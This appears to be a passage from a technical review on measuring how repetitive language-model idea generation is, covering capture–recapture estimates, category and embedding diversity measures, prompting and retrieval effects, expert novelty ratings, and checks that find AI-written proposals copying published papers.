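How often a generator repeats itself is evidence of how many ideas it could produce in total. Kornish and Ulrich borrowed the capture–recapture method from ecology. If someone catches fish in a lake and puts each one back, frequently catching the same fish suggests that the lake contains few.

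Suppose a generator has *T* possible ideas, all equally likely, and each draw is independent. The chance that a particular idea is still missing after *N* draws is (1 − 1/*T*)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−N/T) when *T* is large. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

U = T(1 − e^(−N/T))

A researcher counts the distinct ideas in a sample, *U*, and solves for the total number of possible ideas, *T*. Kornish and Ulrich estimated about 1,000 possible ideas for the narrowest of their five subjects and more than 2,000 for the broader ones. Their samples contained only 232 to 311 ideas each, which makes the estimates sensitive to small errors in *U*. With 300 draws, a space of 1,000 ideas would give about 259 distinct ideas, and a space of 2,000 would give 279, so judging 20 more ideas to be distinct would double the estimate.

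*T* also depends on the definition of a duplicate. As Kornish and Ulrich point out, someone can always change a detail to make a new idea, so the number of possible ideas is finite only if close variants count as one.

Meincke and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-4's ideas for student products, with about 1,200 ideas per session. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, which gave an estimate of about 3,700 possible ideas. With a prompt that had the model list ideas, make them bolder and then describe them, 11.7% were repeats and the estimate was about 4,700. Lowering the repeat rate by about two percentage points therefore raised the estimate by about 1,000 ideas.

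The draws in that experiment weren't independent, because the model's earlier ideas were in its context. This reduces repeats and raises *T*. Meincke and colleagues therefore treat the result as the number of ideas that one technique can produce, which depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### What 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000 would imply

In the 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, *N* is 4,000 and *U* is 200. The solution is almost exactly *T* = 200, since e^(−4,000/200) is about two in a billion. Taken literally, this result means the model could generate only 200 distinct ideas on each topic and wrote each one about 20 times.

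There are two reasons to doubt this. First, false merges by the filter reduce *U* and therefore *T*. Second, the formula assumes that all ideas are equally likely, an assumption Kornish and Ulrich relax later in their paper. A language model generates some ideas repeatedly, which raises the repeat rate, while rare ideas may not appear at all. The formula then gives too small a *T* because it treats the high repeat rate of the common ideas as typical of every idea.

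Unequal probabilities could also explain why the pools of 4,000 contained more distinct ideas than Gupta and Pruthi's pools of 500 would suggest. The formula gives a *T* of only about 140 from their 138 distinct ideas.

A hypothetical generator might have 132 common ideas that account for 98.3% of its output and 10,000 rare ideas that share the other 1.7%. On average, it would produce about 137 distinct ideas in 500 draws and 200 in 4,000, close to both results. The formula would estimate its total at 200, but the true total is 10,132. A generator with a million rare ideas would produce nearly the same counts, so we can't tell from the counts how many rare ideas exist.

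Counting the ideas that appear exactly once would help distinguish a generator with 200 equally likely ideas from one that also has 10,000 rare ideas. After 4,000 draws, there should be practically none in the first case and about 67 in the second. If a pool contains many of these ideas and people confirm that they are distinct, the generator can probably produce more new ones. Finding them by drawing more samples would be slow in the second case, because only about one draw in 60 would give a rare idea.

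## Whether language models really repeat themselves

Language models produce a narrower range of ideas than people, even by measures that don't use embeddings. The size of the gap depends on the measure, and different prompts or reading material can close part of it. When a pipeline keeps 200 of 4,000 seed ideas, its designers need to know how much of the loss comes from the model repeating itself, which better prompts can reduce, and how much comes from an overactive filter, which needs a better rule.

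### How wording affects the comparison

Embeddings can make a model look more repetitive than it is, because a model tends to phrase all its ideas alike while people each write differently. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives examples from a study of fitness products. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both fruit suggestions and merge the two devices.

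Sorting ideas into a fixed list of categories by meaning avoids this problem.

### Kinds of research idea

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) is the largest comparison of this sort for research ideas. They started with 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified a few earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine other model settings then each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea, which gave nine machine-written ideas to compare with each human one.

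GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine, labelled each idea on two axes with seven categories each. The first axis, opportunity, is the kind of gap that makes the work worthwhile, such as conflicting evidence or a missing explanation. The second, method paradigm, is the kind of contribution, such as a proof or a benchmark. A "bridge" opportunity is a need to connect separate lines of work, and a "synthesis" method combines existing theories or techniques.

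Chen and colleagues report entropy divided by its maximum, so a score of 1 means an even spread over all seven categories. The human ideas scored 0.926 for opportunity and 0.920 for method. The models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758 for opportunity and between 0.723 and 0.879 for method. The opportunity scores are equivalent to an even spread over about 6.1 categories for the human ideas and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models' ideas.

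Much of the difference came from the models' more frequent use of bridge opportunities and synthesis. Of the models' ideas, 47.1% to 64.2% had a bridge opportunity, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of the human ideas. The gap was wider for the machine-learning papers alone, as the next table shows.

| Source | Opportunity entropy | Method entropy | Bridge | Synthesis |
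|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.952 | 0.968 | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.699 | 0.896 | 58.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 0.835 | 58.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.605 | 0.855 | 66.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.553 | 0.666 | 70.0% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.809 | 71.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.525 | 0.819 | 71.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.505 | 0.641 | 73.8% | 59.9% |
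| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.438 | 0.683 | 78.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.383 | 0.679 | 82.3% | 51.1% |

Chen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each idea as one sentence without its subject matter, then looked at the main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from the two models they examined, compared with 2.4% of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something (9.1% against 0.9%).

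This is good evidence that the models themselves are narrow, because the category counts don't depend on cosine similarity. But the counts measure kinds of idea, not duplicates. Each model wrote only one idea per paper, and two bridge ideas about different subjects could lead to very different experiments. Individual ideas can also be precise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a specific bottleneck (2.60 against 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3).

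The task may have encouraged bridging, since the prompt told models to analyse several papers and "synthesize" a research gap. Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two models. The share of bridge ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The wording therefore explains little of the gap. However, the neutral prompt still supplied several papers and requested one idea based on them, which itself encourages combining them.

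The human ideas also had an advantage because they came from peer-reviewed papers, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing early ideas with mature ones. People's rough notes might contain more bridge ideas than their publications do.

The labels are less of a concern. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.4-mini's labels for 150 papers. Their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 0.84 for opportunity and 0.81 for method. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers saw the model's labels before judging them and had used the same papers to refine the categories. Even so, labeling errors would have to be very lopsided to turn 12% into 47%.

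*IdeaTaste*, whose judge compares ideas slot by slot, also found that no model matched the variety of human papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* compared keywords instead, using 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Five models wrote the ideas using five agent frameworks, most of which let a model search the literature and revise its ideas. The machine-written ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, while human papers that built on the same starting literature covered 36.5%. This is weaker evidence of repetition, because a pool of varied but unfashionable ideas would also score low. The people writing follow-on papers may also have known about trends that the models couldn't look up.

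### One set of product ideas, several measures

Deng and colleagues measured the same product ideas with both categories and embeddings, so their study shows how much the choice of measure matters. They had 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one after another. A language model then sorted every idea by fitness goal (nine options), psychological need (nine) and product form (ten), which gives 810 possible combinations.

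The embedding measure used the linked-groups rule with a threshold of 0.80. The table compares the two measures for pools of 990 ideas. In the "step by step" rows, the model first wrote short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and finally described the products.

| Source of ideas | Category combinations | Distinct ideas at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default prompt | 89 | 47.8% |
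| GPT-4o, step by step | 162 | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, personas of fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas and step by step | 264 | 100% |
| People | 208 | 98.8% |

Both measures give roughly the same order. The default prompt produces the least variety by either one, so its low count isn't just due to uniform wording. But the embedding measure barely separates the last three rows, because it already counts nearly every idea as distinct. The category counts still show a large difference, between 208 and 264.

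The gap between 47.8% and 98.8% also depends on pool size. When Deng and colleagues drew pools of 100 ideas from the same data, 86.4% of GPT-4o's ideas were distinct, compared with 99.3% of the human ideas. The gap shrank from 51 percentage points to 13 because the linked-groups rule chains fewer ideas together in a smaller pool.

To compare measures with different units, they divided each gap by the typical variation between pools of 100 ideas. The scaled gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 for three category measures and 4.6 for the linked groups. A third method, which compares each idea with the average embedding of all the others, gave 16.4. An average-based measure can therefore exaggerate the difference between people and models, though embeddings don't always do so. One likely reason is that averaging preserves a model's habitual phrasing.

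Two quite different products can fall into the same combination of categories, so 89 combinations doesn't mean 89 distinct ideas. GPT-4o also labelled its own ideas in the main analysis. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling instead, it found 90 combinations in GPT-4o's ideas and 224 in people's, so GPT-4o's labelling didn't create the gap.

Newer models did no better with the default prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 68 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 63. The first idea of each session was especially predictable. The first ideas from ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions. The lowest possible number is 3. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports the opposite trend for student products, with recent models more varied than older ones but still less varied than people, so a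 pipeline can't assume that a newer model will repeat itself less.

### Asking several models instead of one

Using several models would be an easy way to get more variety if each had its own habits. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research hypotheses. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI read 50 materials-science papers and 52 biology papers. For each paper, every model worked in separate sessions to write ten hypotheses that went beyond the paper's findings.

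Bisht and colleagues then calculated Vendi scores from embeddings. Every set contained ten hypotheses, so the highest possible score was 10.

| Set of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Switching from one model to ten added less than one effective hypothesis. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Some of that small difference may come from writing style, which varies between providers' models.

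The low scores are harder to interpret. They follow almost directly from average similarity. For example, ten hypotheses that all had a similarity of 0.72 to one another would score about 3.1. Hypotheses about one paper also share its subject, so it isn't fair to expect them to match the score of 6.5 for different papers. A better comparison would be hypotheses from ten researchers each extending the same paper, but the experiment had no human hypotheses.

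The prompt also required each hypothesis to address a gap or open question identified in the paper. A paper may mention only a few, so the models could have converged on the same ones for good reason. The experiment shows that extra models add little when they all receive this prompt, but it cannot establish how many hypotheses were duplicates.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* found a somewhat larger benefit from mixing models. The average cosine distance was 0.554 between ideas from the same agent framework, 0.570 between ideas from different models and 0.599 between human papers, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap with human papers. For product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* lists pooling models from several companies among the techniques that brought variety close to the human level. The evidence for pooling is better for product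 ideas than for research ideas.

### Personas and prompts

In the fitness study, adding personas worked better than any other single change. Deng and colleagues randomly picked 99 personas from a public dataset, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. In each session, the model wrote from one persona's point of view. This raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, matching the number for people. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs helped less, perhaps because a model associates them all with similar products.

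Deng and colleagues explain the result by two sources of repetition. Different sessions tend to start from the same place, and each session then stays close to its early ideas. A persona changes the starting point but makes the second problem worse, because the model keeps returning to the persona's interests. Writing and revising short titles counteracts this, because the model can change direction before writing a full description. Together, the two methods reached 264 combinations with GPT-4o, 263 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 274 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

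Raising the temperature was much less effective. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's combinations from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the text was often incoherent.

These results show that a default prompt can greatly understate what a model can produce. However, they concern consumer products, and the study didn't measure the quality of the extra ideas. A retired politician's perspective could suggest a new fitness product, but it may add little to a proposal for training a neural network. Deng and colleagues leave scientific discovery as an open question. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that detailed personas did not increase the variety of meaning over time in long simulations involving several models.

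Prompting has produced smaller gains for research problems. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) had models look for analogies in other fields before proposing a solution. This found nearly 3.5 times as many distinct fields as the next best method, but only 1.3 times as many distinct solutions. A model can evidently draw on many more fields and still arrive at similar methods. Simply telling models to search other fields for a solution didn't prevent repetition either.

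Turning on thinking mode narrowed the ideas further in the two models that Chen and colleagues tested. The share of bridge ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Assigning topics, as *IdeaTaste* did, looks more promising for research ideas because it changes where each proposal starts.

### Retrieved literature

Giving a model papers to read can make its ideas either more or less varied, depending on whether the papers change between ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing papers against a prompt that contained only the topic. Ten open-weight models generated 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. For each topic and method of choosing papers, each model received ten sets of eight papers and wrote five ideas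 from each set.

The main comparison used four models from 2025 and measured variety by average cosine distance. Ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled the ideas from all ten sets of papers, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than the topic alone. The fifth method, which follows chains of citations, made almost no difference, and its sets of papers were also the most alike.

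Wang and colleagues measured each paper's influence by removing one paper at a time and checking how much the model's word-by-word predictions for the finished idea changed. In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation. Even when the lists were shuffled, the first paper accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Groups of ideas that relied on more varied papers were also more varied, with a correlation of 0.70. Wang and colleagues haven't tested whether deliberately changing the most influential paper would increase variety.

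The benefit of retrieval may be shrinking. Its average effect on cosine distance was +0.015 for the 2025 models and −0.015 for their 2026 successors. The effect fell mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without retrieved papers. The change differed between model families, so anyone building a pipeline would need to test the model they use.

Embeddings also make this benefit hard to interpret. Ideas based on different papers use different vocabulary, which increases the embedding distance between them even if they all rely on the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distance need not reflect a difference in research question or method.

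The category results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this is a serious problem. Their models were given different papers for every idea and still proposed bridges about half the time or more. In a sample of 1,000 papers, replacing abstracts with summaries of the full papers raised the share of bridge ideas from 45.6% to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9% to 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. New reading material can change an idea's topic without changing the kind of idea. Assigning a different method paradigm to each prompt would target the kind directly, but none of these studies tried that with research ideas.

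## Expert novelty judgments and checks against published work

An idea can be unique within its pool and still repeat a published paper. To check, a pipeline can have experts or a language model rate the idea's novelty, or search the literature for an earlier version. In one large experiment, experts rated machine-written ideas as more novel than human ones. But other experts, told to look for copies, traced about a quarter of a sample of machine-written ideas to existing papers. Several automatic checks can't catch copies without also rejecting many new ideas.

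### Blind reviews of human and AI ideas

For their 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each wrote one idea on one of the seven topics. They matched every human idea with machine-written ideas on the same topic, so that a preference for certain topics couldn't affect the result. This gave three sets of 49:

- human ideas
- AI ideas, which were the proposals that the automatic ranker placed highest
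- hand-picked AI ideas, which the study's first author chose from the same system's proposals

Writing style could have revealed where an idea came from, so a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style and format. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first author also checked that each human idea had kept its content.

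Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of any idea. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | Hand-picked AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

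Some reviewers give higher scores than others, so Si and colleagues also compared each reviewer's average for AI ideas with the same reviewer's average for human ideas. By this measure, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher for novelty. The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer, but the small difference in feasibility was not.

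The human ideas probably weren't the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experiment therefore compares the system's highest-ranked proposals with fairly typical ideas from researchers, who spent an average of 5.5 hours on each.

Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Averaging more than 100 reviews per set of ideas can still reveal a real difference between the sets, but one idea's score is weak evidence about that idea.

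### Why the ratings don't validate deduplication

The reviewers rated each idea separately and never judged whether two ideas were the same. Two near-copies could both have received high novelty scores, because novelty meant difference from existing work, not from other ideas in the pool.

The reviewers also saw only ideas that had survived the similarity threshold, so their reviews provide no evidence about whether the filter wrongly deleted distinct ideas. The ranker and the first author chose 17 of the same ideas, so the two AI sets contained 81 different ideas, drawn from the about 1,400 that survived from 28,000 seed ideas.

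The overlap of 17 also shows how much depends on the ranking that follows deduplication, since a good idea can survive deduplication and still be lost if the ranker places it too low. If the ranker and the first author had each chosen at random from 200 surviving ideas per topic, their selections would have shared about two ideas. The actual overlap was much larger, but about two thirds of their choices still differed, and the hand-picked set had higher average scores on all five measures.

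### Scores after researchers carried out the ideas

In the follow-up experiment, Si and colleagues tested whether the ideas kept their ratings after researchers carried them out. Researchers named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of those topics. They completed 43 projects, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and each submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing who or what had proposed each idea.

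| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas lost their lead, but this doesn't prove that the human ideas were better. When each idea counted once, none of the differences between the two groups' scores after execution was statistically significant. Some were significant when each review counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

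Changes to the experiments explain little of the drop. In six of the AI projects, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusion. A more likely reason is that reviewers could see results. They had often assumed before execution that a method would work, but afterwards they pointed out weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

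The scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so using review scores to choose which of two near-duplicate proposals to keep may add little.

The fall of about one point in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the central method stayed the same. Reviewers may recognise a known method more easily in a finished paper than in a proposal that gives it a new name.

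### Searching for copies of published work

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents came from three places:

- 36 new proposals, written with the released code from the 2024 experiment
- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples
- ten papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results

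The experts scored similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 meant much of it combined methods from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm each case.

The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. These were seven of the 36 new proposals, two of the four published examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers. In another six cases, the authors couldn't be reached, and including these cases would raise the share to 36%.

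One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", received an average overall score of 6 from the reviewers in 2024, well above the average for AI ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched every part of its method to a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. The paper's authors agreed that the method was the same.

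In 80 of the 298 reviews, the 2024 reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel. But they also had to assess several other qualities, and nobody had told them to expect copies.

The experts' instructions may have pushed them in the other direction. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures include these corrections. The experts could also have missed sources, which would make the true rate higher. With only 50 documents, the 24% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

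The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that language models copy more often than people do. The pipeline's own literature check missed all seven of the copied new proposals.

### Why automatic detectors miss copies

To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals, with instructions to disguise the source. They tested two language models as detectors in three ways: with the source paper supplied, with a literature search, and from memory alone.

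| Detector | Source supplied | Literature search | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

They also tried 36 of the disguised papers on OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector. Neither caught any.

Both language models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the search was the weaker step. If Claude recognised 88.8% of the sources that its search found, the search must have found only about 58% of them (0.513 / 0.888). For GPT-4o, the figure is 77%. Deduplication within a pool avoids this problem because the pipeline already holds every idea that could be a duplicate.

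Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a detector that labelled everything as plagiarism would have scored 100%. These figures therefore don't show how many original proposals the detectors would mislabel.

### The AI Scientist's novelty check

The AI Scientist checks each idea for novelty before running an experiment. A language model receives the idea's title and a description of a few sentences, then writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. The model receives up to ten results and can search again, for up to ten rounds. The system discards the idea if the model classifies it as not novel, or hasn't classified it after ten rounds.

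Passing a novelty check does not guarantee that an idea will lead to a useful experiment. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, 2025) found that five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and many of the others gave flawed or misleading results.

The three copied papers that Gupta and Pruthi found show that the check can miss earlier work. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often it also rejects new ideas. They tested it alongside six other existing checks and their own method, ClaimNov, on two main sets of proposals.

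The first set contained 380 disguised copies of 95 recent machine-learning papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper in four ways. The lightest disguise only turned the abstract into a proposal, while the heaviest changed the motivation, terminology and order of presentation. Each check compared a copy with a list of up to 20 papers that included the source, so the correct result was to reject the copy. Liu and colleagues then removed the source from the list and ran the check again, so the correct result was to accept it.

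The second set contained 400 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 generated from papers published in 2025. For each idea, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that none of the idea's contributions appeared in a selection of similar earlier papers, but that at least one appeared in a paper published after March 2026. Rejecting one of these ideas counted as a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in all the checks below, and limited any searches to the supplied papers.

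| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the source | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| The 2024 pipeline of Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's check caught every copy, but it also rejected more than half of the ideas in the second set. It named the right source for only 292 of the 380 copies, so some of its correct rejections were based on the wrong paper. CoI-Agent, another system that writes research ideas, had far fewer false alarms. Its prompt defines sameness more strictly, as something close to plagiarism.

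The check from the 2024 pipeline rejected 96% of the second set, although it had originally removed only about 1% of proposals. Both versions reject a proposal if any retrieved paper has the same problem and approach. But Liu and colleagues used a newer model as the judge, tested different ideas and compared them with a fixed list of closely related papers. Like a similarity threshold, a check's rejection rate may not hold for a new model or collection of papers.

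Embeddings did poorly on these sets. Liu and colleagues tried rejecting a proposal if its highest cosine similarity to any listed paper was above a threshold. The share of copies this caught was only 21 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, compared with 57 points for a word-matching method and 95 for ClaimNov. The test was somewhat unfair to embeddings because the lists for the second set were much longer, with a median of 174 papers, and a longer list gives a new idea more chances to resemble a listed paper.

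Removing the source is also a useful test of deduplication. A team could add reworded copies of some ideas to a pool and count how many of the copies the filter deletes. The team could then remove the originals and any other versions of them, and run the filter again. Any copies the filter still deleted would be false merges.

### Comparing proposals claim by claim

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into its separate contributions before judging the whole.

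1. GPT-4o-mini extracts one to four claims and labels each as a problem, method, result or resource, such as a dataset.
2. An embedding search finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers.
3. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for full coverage.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, matches and ratings. It then decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the proposal describes.

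ClaimNov also calculates a coverage score for each claim. It converts each rating to a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then sorts the results from highest to lowest. Each match counts half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Here e₁ is the converted rating of the best match. If a claim has three matches rated 5, 3 and 1, the converted ratings are 1, 0.5 and 0. Its coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 1.75 = 0.71, and its novelty is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The proposal's overall novelty is a weighted average of its claims' novelty scores, but the last step uses the full set of matches rather than a cutoff on this average.

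Liu and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the method to see which parts mattered. In one, the final judge read the eight most similar abstracts instead of the claims and ratings. This version caught 373 of the 380 copies, six more than the full method, but its false-alarm rate was 11.8%, compared with 1.5% for the full method. The other version rejected a proposal if any one paper covered a central claim. It caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the second set. Splitting a proposal into claims therefore helps only if the final decision still considers the proposal as a whole.

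This matters most for proposals that mix old and new contributions, as most research does. Liu and colleagues made 100 such proposals by adding one contribution from an earlier paper to an idea from the second set. ClaimNov kept 91, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent, 18 for The AI Scientist and none for the 2024 pipeline's check. But ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first among its matches in only 25 cases, while a simple word-matching search did so in 74. A pipeline meant to credit earlier work would need a separate search to find it.

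### Repeats that nobody disguised

ClaimNov was much less successful with repeats that arose by accident. Sonnet 4.6 had generated 3,000 ideas, and Opus 4.6 matched 837 of them to an earlier paper that did the same thing. Liu and colleagues tested 407 of these. ClaimNov rejected only 17.7%, while the abstract-reading judge rejected 55.0%. Some of Opus's matches were probably wrong. People checked 15 of them and judged nine to be real repeats. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine, and the abstract-reading judge rejected seven. The abstract-reading judge also rejected three of the six ideas that people considered new.

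At the rates above, in a pool of 40 accidental repeats and 160 new ideas, ClaimNov would remove about 7 repeats and 2 new ideas. The abstract-reading judge would remove about 22 repeats and 19 new ideas. ClaimNov is better if losing a new idea is much worse than testing a repeat. The abstract-reading judge might be better if experiments are expensive and the pool has plenty of good ideas.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain too, because some of the 400 supposedly new ideas may not have been new. People read 45 of them, including some chosen because it was unclear whether they were new, and judged that earlier papers had already done 17. Adjusting for how they chose the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the full set was new. Of the 28 ideas that people confirmed as new, The AI Scientist's check still wrongly rejected 11. ClaimNov rejected only two, but it also failed to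 reject any of the 17 that people considered already done.

The test may also have been easier than the task would be in practice because Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the copies, and because the lists of papers were short. When Liu and colleagues expanded the lists from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 heavily disguised copies, down from 35.

### Language models as judges of novelty

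Some pipelines skip the literature search and ask a language model to score an idea. In 2024, Si and colleagues tested whether models could separate the ideas in the top quarter of the reviewers' scores from those in the bottom quarter. The best model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for The AI Scientist's automatic reviewer. Both figures were below the agreement among human reviewers, which was also low at 56.1%.

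More recent models also disagree with experts, as Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) showed in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They studied research questions, which say what to investigate without proposing a method. A language model reconstructed the questions behind 746 published computer-science papers. Other models then read the earlier work that influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own.

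For 50 cases, two experts and two language models judged whether the authors' question or the best of five from GPT-5.5 was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question was which.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

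The two experts gave the same answer in 60% of cases, but each agreed with the language models in only 22% to 40%. The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. The language models may have favored questions that sounded as if they filled a gap in the literature.

The judge models' scores also depended on how they compared the questions. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49.1% when they scored all the questions together. GPT-5.5 had an advantage in both settings because the best of its five questions was compared with a single question from the authors.

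The experts' preference may partly reflect hindsight, because the authors' questions came from finished papers. The percentages are uncertain because there were only two experts and 50 cases. Newer language models might also judge better. Even so, the experts and the language models clearly had opposite preferences.

A more specific prompt seems to help. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, the authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35. The judge could identify the weakness the experts had noticed, but only when the prompt named it.

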